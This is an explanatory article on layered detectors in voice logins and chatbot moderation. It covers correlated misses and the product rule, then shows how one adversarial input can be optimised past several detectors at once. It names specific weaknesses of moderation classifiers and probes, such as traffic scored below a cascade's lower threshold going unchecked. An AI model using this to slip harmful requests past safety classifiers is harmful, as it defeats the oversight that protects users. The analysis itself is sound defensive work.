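# Adversarial inputs that pass several detectors in a row: voice authentication and language model moderation

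## How detectors are stacked, and why their error rates are multiplied

In computer security, a detector is a program that accepts or rejects an input, as a spam filter or fingerprint reader does. Every detector makes mistakes, so designers often place several in a row, hoping that one will stop what another lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth. If each of two detectors lets through one harmful input in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the error rates multiply and only one harmful input in a hundred gets past both. This calculation fails when someone can design a single input to defeat both detectors, as researchers have done for voice logins and the filters around chatbots.

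### A voice login and a moderated chatbot

Some banks let customers identify themselves over the phone by voice. A speaker verifier (called automatic speaker verification, or ASV, in research papers) compares the caller's speech with a recording the customer made when enrolling, and decides whether both come from the same person. Verifiers have little or no ability to reject fakes, so a good imitation can pass. Designers therefore add a spoof detector (a "countermeasure", or CM), which decides whether the speech comes from a live human or was synthesised, converted from another voice or replayed from a recording. The spoof detector doesn't check whose voice it is. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical bank where the spoof detector comes first and a caller reaches the account only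 if both systems accept the speech.

Banks use voice checks alongside other checks. Wells Fargo told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that a voiceprint alone will not open an account and that customers must also provide other proof of identity. Synthetic-voice detectors are newer. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that banks are exploring them, typically as one layer of a broader system of authentication and fraud monitoring.

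Chatbot moderation has more parts than voice authentication. A company that offers a language model to the public usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, then adds detectors in case it fails to refuse. One filter can read the user's prompt before the model answers, and another can read the answer before the user does. A filter may be a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts or responses as allowed or not, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that probes add little computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. This work at Google DeepMind informed the misuse probes that now run in the company's Gemini models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)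 lists comparable layers: refusals by the model, monitors around it, and offline detection afterwards.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Each detector in such a row is a stage. Inside a stage there is usually a score and a threshold. The spoof detector in the bank example gives every recording a number, and accepts the recording if the number exceeds a preset value; the speaker verifier does the same with its comparison of two voices. A stage can then err in two directions. A miss is a harmful input that the stage accepts, such as a cloned voice that passes for live speech or a request for help with a weapon that a guard model labels harmless. A false alarm is a legitimate input that the stage rejects. (Voice researchers attach the words the other way round: the verifier's job is to detect the customer, so their "miss" is a customer turned away and their "false alarm" an impostor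 let in.)

Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. The company widened that band for its model Claude Fable 5, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests. In biology it went further and blocked almost all questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company achieved this by rewriting the rules behind the classifier and retraining it. Loosening the old classifier's threshold would also have cut the diversions, but presumably by admitting more harmful requests along with the harmless ones.

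The right threshold depends on how often each kind of input arrives and how much harm each error does. Kinnunen and colleagues give the example of a bank where 99% of login attempts come from genuine customers. Even if one fraud costs the bank far more than turning away one customer, the total loss from rejected customers may exceed the total loss from fraud. A stage that rejects nearly everything misses very few attacks, but it is useless because it also rejects nearly all genuine users.

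### Veto pipelines and escalation cascades

Engineers use "cascade" for two layouts that behave very differently. In both, one stage runs before another, but they differ in which inputs the first stage passes on.

A veto pipeline accepts an input only if every stage accepts it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of seven safeguards around a language model, call this rule a "unanimity veto". In the bank login, the spoof detector passes the recordings it accepts to the speaker verifier, which can still reject them. If each stage misses 10% of harmful inputs, and the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one stage doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same input, then 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful inputs get past both stages.

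In an escalation cascade, a first stage that is cheap to run screens all traffic and forwards only the inputs it flags as suspicious. A more expensive second stage then decides whether to reject them. Inputs that the first stage accepts go through without further checks. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful inputs and the second rejects 90% of those, the cascade stops 81% and misses 19%. That is nineteen times the 1% that the same detectors, with the same individual miss rates, let through when the second checks what the first accepts.

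Designers accept a cascade's higher miss rate because cascading saves money and rejects fewer legitimate users. The system refuses a user only if both stages flag the input, so two independent stages with false alarm rates of 1% wrongly reject one legitimate input in ten thousand. The first stage can therefore be very strict. For example, if it misses only 1% of harmful inputs but flags 10% of legitimate ones, and the second stage misses 10% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of legitimate ones, the cascade misses 10.9% of harmful inputs, barely more than the second stage would alone, and rejects 0.1% of legitimate ones.

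*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both layouts around Anthropic's Claude models. An earlier defence combined a classifier for prompts with a separate classifier for answers. A later one screens every exchange with a small classifier and sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The small classifier costs roughly a third as much to run as the large one, but accounts for about 77% of the total running cost because it screens everything. Its threshold was set to flag the vast majority of the attacks in internal test data, which was practical because a flag sends the exchange to the larger classifier instead of triggering a refusal. A further version, with a probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system. The classifiers themselves also changed between those two systems, so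 the difference is not due to the layout alone.

A cascade can miss many attacks that its second stage would catch alone, depending on the first stage. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this in cascades that screen web traffic for attacks. When the second-stage model checked all traffic, it missed 1% of one family of attacks that had been left out of training. When a simple text-statistics model screened the traffic first and forwarded only the most suspicious fifth, the cascade missed 81% of that family. The miss rate fell to 21% with a stronger language model as the first stage, and to 3% with a screen that was trained without attack data and scored requests by how unusual they looked. On recent real exploits, however, the cascade with the unusualness screen missed 27%, compared with 2% for the second stage alone. *WebOverlay* (2026) found the same limitation in a harmless setting, the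 detection of pop-ups on web pages. Halving the traffic to the second stage caused the first stage to lose about a third of the pop-ups, which later stages could not recover.

Kramár and colleagues use a hybrid with two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one are flagged, and only those in between go to a language model. The upper threshold lets the probe catch attacks that the language model would have missed, which a plain escalation cascade cannot do. In their tests, the hybrid missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while sending it less than 10% of prompts. The hybrid is still weak at the lower threshold, because a harmful prompt that scores below it gets no further check.

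### The product rule and the exact joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that every stage misses. In a veto pipeline, it is also the miss rate of the whole system. The usual way to estimate it is the product rule, which multiplies the miss rates measured separately for each stage.

*t-DCF* (2018) introduced what became voice researchers' standard measure of performance, a cost function for a spoof detector and a speaker verifier working together. It treats the two systems as independent and multiplies their error probabilities. Kinnunen and colleagues kept that step when they extended the measure. In the extended version, the probability that a fake voice gets in is the share of fakes that the spoof detector accepts times the share that the verifier accepts.

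The same calculation appears in work on language models. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give an example with illustrative rates, in which an input filter stops 70% of a certain kind of attack, the model refuses 60%, and an output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, so 6% of attacks succeed. The rule also works when a stage cannot detect some attack, because that stage's miss rate is 1 and leaves the product unchanged.

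Multiplying error rates becomes more appealing as the number of stages grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with several mediocre ones that each fail one time in ten. If ten of the mediocre safeguards were independent, they would all fail together once in ten billion times. Few engineers would believe that figure for a real system, and some papers correct for dependence. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, multiplies the miss rates of its layers, then repeats the estimate with a correlation factor between 0 and 1 because several layers rely on the same reading of a prompt's meaning. For two stages that each miss 10%, a factor of 0.5 raises the estimate from 1% to about 3.2%. The formula is a heuristic, though, and a heuristic is unnecessary for two stages.

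Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two stages that judge the same inputs. Record each stage's result on a harmful input as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two records is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of each record is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, which for yes-or-no records goes by the name phi (φ). Rearranged, as Alotaibi and Ahmed state it, this becomes an exact identity:

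joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The product rule is the special case φ = 0. With both miss rates at 0.1, the square root equals 0.09, so the probability that both detectors miss a harmful input is 0.01 (1%) when φ = 0 and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055 (5.5%) when φ = 0.5. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful inputs at the same two stages.

| φ | Missed by both | Missed by exactly one | Caught by both | Veto pipeline misses | Escalation cascade misses |
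|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 855 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | 10% |

When detectors tend to miss the same adversarial inputs, more of those inputs get through a veto pipeline. An escalation cascade lets fewer through, because a miss at either stage is enough to pass an input and overlapping misses affect fewer inputs in total. At a phi of 1, the two layouts perform the same because the second stage always gives the same result as the first.

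A second veto stage also remains useful when its errors are correlated with those of the first. At a phi of 0.5, it catches 45 of the 100 harmful inputs that the first stage missed, compared with 90 under independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that a second stage reduces the joint miss rate whenever it blocks anything the first admits; correlation determines how much of the gain expected under independence remains.

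Phi cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one stage misses 10% and another misses 1%. The overlap is greatest when the weaker stage misses everything that the stronger one misses, which makes the joint miss rate 1%. The weaker stage then contributes nothing, but because it also misses a further 9% that the stronger one catches, the identity gives a phi of only 0.30. If both miss rates were 10%, a phi of 0.30 would mean a joint miss rate of 3.7%, a real improvement on either stage alone. Comparing phi across pairs of detectors with different miss rates can therefore mislead, and a low value does not prove that a pair is diverse.

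Even if phi is unknown, the joint miss rate never exceeds the miss rate of the best stage. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, gives this guarantee alongside the product rule and describes independence as "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". It also models a common cause that defeats every layer at once. If such a cause accounts for 2% of harmful inputs, ten stages with miss rates of 10% each have a joint miss rate of about 2%, and adding an eleventh would not help. The product rule would give a joint miss rate of one in ten billion for the same ten stages.

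The identity covers only two stages. With three or more, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the joint miss rate. The identity also assumes that both stages judge the same input, but Alotaibi and Ahmed note that some safeguards rewrite the prompt or add instructions to it, so the next stage receives something different.

### False alarms add up

In a veto pipeline, every added stage is another chance to reject a legitimate input. Five independent stages, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, reject about 4.9% of legitimate inputs, because only 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, pass all five. Correlation between false alarms lowers this total, which stays at 1% if all five stages reject the same legitimate inputs. An operator would therefore like the stages to make the same mistakes on legitimate inputs but different mistakes on harmful ones, and there is no reason to expect a given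 pair of detectors to do both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. Individually, the safeguards refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts. If those refusals were independent, at least one safeguard would be expected to refuse 81% of the prompts. The actual figure was 60%, because the refusals overlapped. But when all seven ran as one system, it refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven change what the model generates, and together they produced refusals that neither caused separately. The stack was experimental and built around an older open model, and its refusal rates were too high for any commercial service, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The result does show that combining separately measured error rates can give a wrong estimate for the whole stack, even without an attack.

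The product rule rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the misses of different stages are unrelated. Developers already doubt this. OpenAI, for example, trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Detectors that share training data or an underlying model may well miss the same inputs.

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that a rate measured on one set of inputs still holds when someone chooses the inputs. Kinnunen and colleagues keep separate error rates for casual impostors, who make no effort to sound like the customer, and for spoofing attacks, because a verifier that stops nearly all of the former may admit many of the latter. An adversarial input is one that someone changes on purpose, often by automated search, so that a detector misjudges it. An adaptive attacker does this using knowledge of the defence or by probing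 it. The attacker may have white-box access, which shows the detector's internals, or black-box access, which shows at most its decisions or scores. An input made against one detector may also work against another, which researchers call transfer. The relevant figure against such an attacker is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through the defence and obtain the harmful result. Multiplying miss rates from ordinary test data does not reliably predict it.

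## Why separately built detectors miss the same inputs

Two teams that never communicate can still build detectors whose misses are correlated, even if nobody attacks either one. Some harmful inputs are harder to recognise than others, and the hard ones tend to get past both detectors. Software engineers discovered this in the 1980s, when they hoped to make aircraft and nuclear reactors safer by running several separately written programs side by side.

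### How uneven difficulty produces correlation

In 1985 David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published a model of such programs that applies equally well to detectors. Imagine every detector that competent teams might build for a given task. For a harmful input x, let θ(x) be the share of those detectors that miss it, which measures how hard x is. An operator picks two of the detectors at random. Neither choice affects the other, so both detectors miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful inputs, written E[ ], gives:

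miss rate of each detector = E[θ]

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here (E[θ])² is the joint miss rate given by the product rule, and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. For detectors drawn from the same pool, the product rule therefore gives the lowest joint miss rate an operator can expect, and any variation in difficulty raises the actual rate above it.

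Suppose 90% of harmful inputs are easy, and each detector misses them with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, and each detector misses them with probability 0.5. Each detector's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.35%, but the true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is seven times as high and corresponds to a phi of 0.39. Hard inputs make up 10% of the total but 85% of the first detector's misses, so an input that gets past the first detector gets past the second 43% of the time, compared with 5.9% for all harmful inputs.

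The gap widens as the pipeline grows. Almost everything that two detectors miss is hard, so each further detector only halves what remains.

| Detectors in the veto pipeline | Product rule | True joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.021% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0.00007% | 0.31% |

In this model, the detectors are independent on any single input, and the correlation appears only when easy and hard inputs are pooled. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when small models made rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers by one model to the same question scattered independently around their average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But across questions, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, because the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

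### When different methods do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both detectors come from one pool, so that an input has the same difficulty for each. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in 1989. If teams build one detector by method A and the other by method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

joint miss rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

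A covariance can be zero or negative. Suppose the numbers are the same as before, but the 10% of inputs that are hard for method A are all easy for method B, and vice versa. Each detector still misses 5.9%, but the joint miss rate is 0.11%, less than a third of what independence would give. If the two hard sets overlap only by chance, so that 1% of inputs are hard for both, the covariance is zero and the product rule is exact.

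Using two methods is therefore not enough; they must also tend to fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the formula to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. If some underlying property makes an input harder for both, the covariance cannot be negative. Ghanem expects more from tools that don't learn from examples, such as a proof checker, which has no learned model of normal code. However, such tools cover only the kinds of flaw they were built to find.

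### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The model shows that independence is unlikely but not how large the error is in practice. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) measured the error for N-version programming. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer.

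Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

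Knight and Leveson's programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

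About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and in their preliminary analysis every one of these shared faults appeared at both universities. One was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student tested for only one of these values. The fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones, because the people who write the tests are prone to the same misconceptions.

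Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single flaw or event defeats several components at once. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, such a failure is the extreme case in which θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, equals 1.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that stricter development would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

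In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The published accounts of the UCLA experiment gave no failure rates and no test of independence. Knight and Leveson's own programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the test cases in that experiment may have been deliberately difficult. A NASA project with 20 programs from four universities also found that failures were not independent. Its results were later published in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the project team. A stricter development process might reduce shared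 faults, but the critics had not measured whether it does.

Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed it was useless. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. Had the programs failed independently, the vote's failure rate would have been about one in a million. This gap matters most for systems that must almost never fail, and Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

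In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 language models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many took the same geometric shortcut, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them, which is smaller when the points form an obtuse triangle. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

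### What learned detectors have in common

The students in 1986 shared a specification and some gaps in their knowledge of geometry. Detectors that learn from examples can share much more, including training data, a base model and the accidental features they rely on.

Two detectors trained on the same examples are exposed to the same gaps and wrong labels. If the data contain no example of a type of attack, both may miss it. The size of this effect is hard to isolate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with probes trained to judge whether a claim is true. They paired probes from different models and trained each pair first on the same claims, then on separate halves of the data. Separating the data lowered the error correlation by 0.04 for one type of probe and left it unchanged for another. The share of false claims that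 both probes accepted did not change. Sharing individual examples therefore had little effect in this case. Both halves came from the same datasets, though, so sharing a source could still have a larger effect.

Detectors are more closely linked when they share a base model. Many guard models start as copies of the same openly available language model, and further training changes only part of what they have learned. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the effect of this kind of sharing in programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Majority votes among programs from a mix of sources achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

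Two detectors with different designs can also learn the same superficial cue, which makes any input without it hard for both. If most fake recordings in a training set come from one speech synthesiser with a faint hiss, two spoof detectors may both learn to rely on the hiss, and a cleaner fake will get past both. Language models that check code for vulnerabilities show a comparable weakness. Ghanem cites experiments by Ullah and colleagues in which renaming parts of a program reversed GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions reversed it in about one case in four.

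### Correlated errors across language models

Operators often hope to avoid these problems by buying detectors from different companies. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from tests of language models, where researchers can compare many models' answers to the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random picks among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against an expected 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither. These percentages do not translate into a phi, because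 a detector can only accept or reject, so two detectors that miss the same input always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for a pipeline is how often their misses coincide.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, then divides by the largest difference possible. Across 130 models, this measure rose with capability, even though the study compared each model only with models from other developers. Better detectors will each miss fewer inputs, but if the trend also holds for detectors, a larger share of their remaining misses will overlap.

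Studies from 2026 measured how little additional judges can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average phi between their errors was 0.39, the same as in the worked example above. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. A judgment counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.

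How hard an input is for people explains little of these shared errors. Kohli found that it accounted for only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Both findings are consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, because θ(x) measures how hard an input is for the detectors, and an input can be obvious to a person but hard for every model. An operator therefore cannot find the shared misses by looking for inputs that seem difficult to people.

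Correlation between pairs also understates how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks.

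Shared errors do more damage to a majority vote than to a veto pipeline. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. All 15 were wrong on the remaining 1.6%, which is the comparable miss rate for a veto pipeline, though 15 stages would also raise many false alarms.

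Choosing models from different makers reduces the correlation between their errors, but does not necessarily reduce how often both miss the same input. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, yet the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors. The rest came from the individual error rates, so pairing a model with a less accurate one from another family can cancel the benefit of diversity.

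When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' yes-or-no answers with probes that read their activations, joint errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. They fell because the probes were more accurate; the errors were no less correlated than before. Joint errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset, which is a much larger difference than the one between same-family and cross-family pairs.

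## How one input is optimised against several detectors

If detectors miss harmful inputs independently, multiplying their miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate for harmful inputs that arrive at random. But an attacker can keep changing one harmful input until every detector accepts it. Success then depends on how large a change is needed and how hard it is to find. A very low joint miss rate does not guarantee that the change will be large or hard to find.

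### How far an input has to move

In a simple model, two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe every harmful input. Each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Stage A accepts an input if x₁ exceeds 2, and stage B accepts it if x₂ exceeds 2. Each stage misses 2.3% of harmful inputs, and only 0.05% get past both.

An attacker starting at the origin, the centre of the distribution, must move the input 2 units to get past stage A. To get past both stages, the attacker must move it 2 units in each of two perpendicular directions, a total distance of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. Adding the second stage makes a random input 44 times less likely to pass but lengthens the move by only 41%. With k stages of this kind, each testing a different number, the joint miss rate shrinks exponentially while the distance grows as 2√k.

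| Stages | Joint miss rate | Distance from the origin past all stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 6 in 10⁹ | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4 in 10¹⁷ | 6.3 |

Trying a billion random inputs a second would get one past all ten stages about every ten months. An attacker who knows in which direction to change an input can get it past all ten with a change only about three times as large as the one needed to defeat a single stage.

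The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, shows that better-designed stages would not avoid this problem. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied it to the errors of image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If random draws land in a set of inputs with probability μ, at least half of all draws lie within a distance of −Φ⁻¹(μ) from that set, whatever its shape. Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a share μ of the distribution lies. If a pipeline misses one harmful input in a billion, then at least half of all harmful inputs lie within 6.0 units of one that every stage accepts. For the ten stages in the table, the limit is 8.3. Designers can raise these limits only by lowering the joint miss rate, and the distance grows slowly as that rate falls.

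Such distances are small for inputs made of many numbers. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a simple linear classifier errs on 1% of small colour images with random noise added. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the noise typically changes it by a distance of 5.54, but a deliberate change of 0.23 is enough to cause an error. Several neural networks roughly followed the same relationship. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved a similar result for points on a high-dimensional sphere, linking the error rate to the average distance from an error for any model. However, real voices and prompts do not follow a normal distribution, and these theorems show that a nearby error exists but not that anyone can find it.

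### Conflict between the stages

Now suppose that stage A still accepts an input if x₁ exceeds 2, but stage B accepts it only if x₁ is below 1. By itself, stage B misses 84% of harmful inputs. The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 1.9%. The true rate is zero because no number is both above 2 and below 1, so optimisation cannot get a harmful input past both stages.

Most pairs of detectors fall between these extremes. Suppose each stage measures how far an input lies along its own direction in the plane, and accepts anything beyond 2 units. If the two directions form an angle θ, the shortest move past both stages is 2/cos(θ/2). This distance is 2.83 at 90 degrees, as in the first example. It rises to 4 at 120 degrees, where moving towards one stage's acceptance region means moving away from the other's. It is 7.7 at 150 degrees and grows without limit as the directions approach opposite.

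The joint miss rate also falls, but the attack doesn't become harder by nearly as much. Compared with independent stages, two stages at 120 degrees miss about 160 times fewer harmful inputs (about 3 in a million), but the attacker has to move only 41% further.

A pipeline therefore resists an input chosen by an attacker to the extent that passing one stage makes another harder to pass. Independent stages do not create this conflict, because an attacker can adjust the features that one stage responds to without disturbing those that matter to the others.

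Designers cannot make the detectors' requirements completely contradictory, because legitimate inputs have to pass every stage. The requirements must conflict only for harmful inputs, and the attacker's aim can help because it limits how the input can be changed. A cloned voice must still sound like the customer, and a reworded request must still produce the dangerous answer. A pipeline is secure if any change that gets a harmful input through all the stages also makes it useless to the attacker.

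### The joint objective

Let gᵢ(x) be the score that stage i gives to input x, adjusted so that the stage accepts x when the score is below zero. An attacker looks for an x that remains harmful and satisfies a set of constraints:

g₁(x) < 0, g₂(x) < 0, …, gₖ(x) < 0

Search methods usually work on one number at a time, so the textbook alternative is to minimise a weighted sum:

λ₁g₁(x) + λ₂g₂(x) + … + λₖgₖ(x)

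The weights λ set how much each stage counts. If the stages are neural networks, an attacker with access to them can calculate the gradient of this sum, which shows how to change each part of the input to alter the sum fastest. The attacker changes the input slightly to lower the sum, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

The two forms are not equivalent. Scores of −5 and +1 sum to −4, which looks like a success, but the second stage still rejects the input. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste", because the search has used up its permitted change on a requirement that was already met. Better weights can prevent this, but nobody knows them in advance, and they may need to change during the search. Another option is to minimise the largest score instead of the sum,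 since the largest score is below zero exactly when every stage accepts the input.

Opposing gradients cause a different problem, because a step that lowers one score may raise another, so the search keeps losing progress. Bryniarski and colleagues dealt with both problems by working only on a requirement that the input still failed and removing from each step the part that would disturb the other requirement.

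This method was tested on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Small changes to an image can make a classifier name the wrong object, so designers add a detector that rejects altered images. The attacker then has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image. The table gives the attack's success rates against four published detectors, each set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

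| Detector | Success rate in the designers' tests | Success rate with the improved search |
|---|---|---|
| Planted "honeypot" patterns | 2% | 100% |
| Internal activations | at most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity to small transformations | at most 9% | 93% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

Bryniarski and colleagues replaced part of the last detector's original design with a neural network, so the result for that detector is less direct. For the other three, they used the designers' own models. When they allowed a somewhat larger change to the input, the success rate rose to 100% against all four detectors.

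A detector rejects the input whether the attacker's search failed or the detectors really conflict. The designers of these four detectors took their failed attacks as evidence of robustness. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns of a related error called gradient masking, in which a defence seems strong only because the attack cannot optimise through it. An operator therefore needs more than a failed attack to show that two stages conflict.

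### What image-classifier research established

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) set the pattern for later studies by attacking ten methods of detecting altered images. They used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and defeated all ten methods when they had full knowledge of the detector. Five methods did not increase how much an attacker had to change an image, three increased it slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

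One of the ten detectors was a veto pipeline, with a classifier after each of several layers of the network. Its designers had reported that the first classifier caught 80% of altered images with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested it with a stronger attack that took no account of the detector. The first classifier caught 62% of altered digits and wrongly rejected 37% of genuine ones. The whole pipeline rejected 92% of genuine digits and 98% of genuine photographs, so it was useless even without an adaptive attacker.

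The detector that was hardest to fool ran each image through the network many times, switching off different parts at random, and rejected images whose answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered using Carlini and Wagner's first joint objective. They then optimised each image against many random versions of the network at once and succeeded 98% of the time. For photographs, they had to change the image about five times as much as usual, though people still could not see the difference. An image that works on many random versions has to exploit something they share, which is as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen.

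In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. They put three of these detectors in a veto pipeline and minimised an objective based on the largest of their scores. The average change needed to fool the classifier rose by about 60%, from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, but the changes were still imperceptible. By comparison, going from one requirement to four in the geometric example would double the distance.

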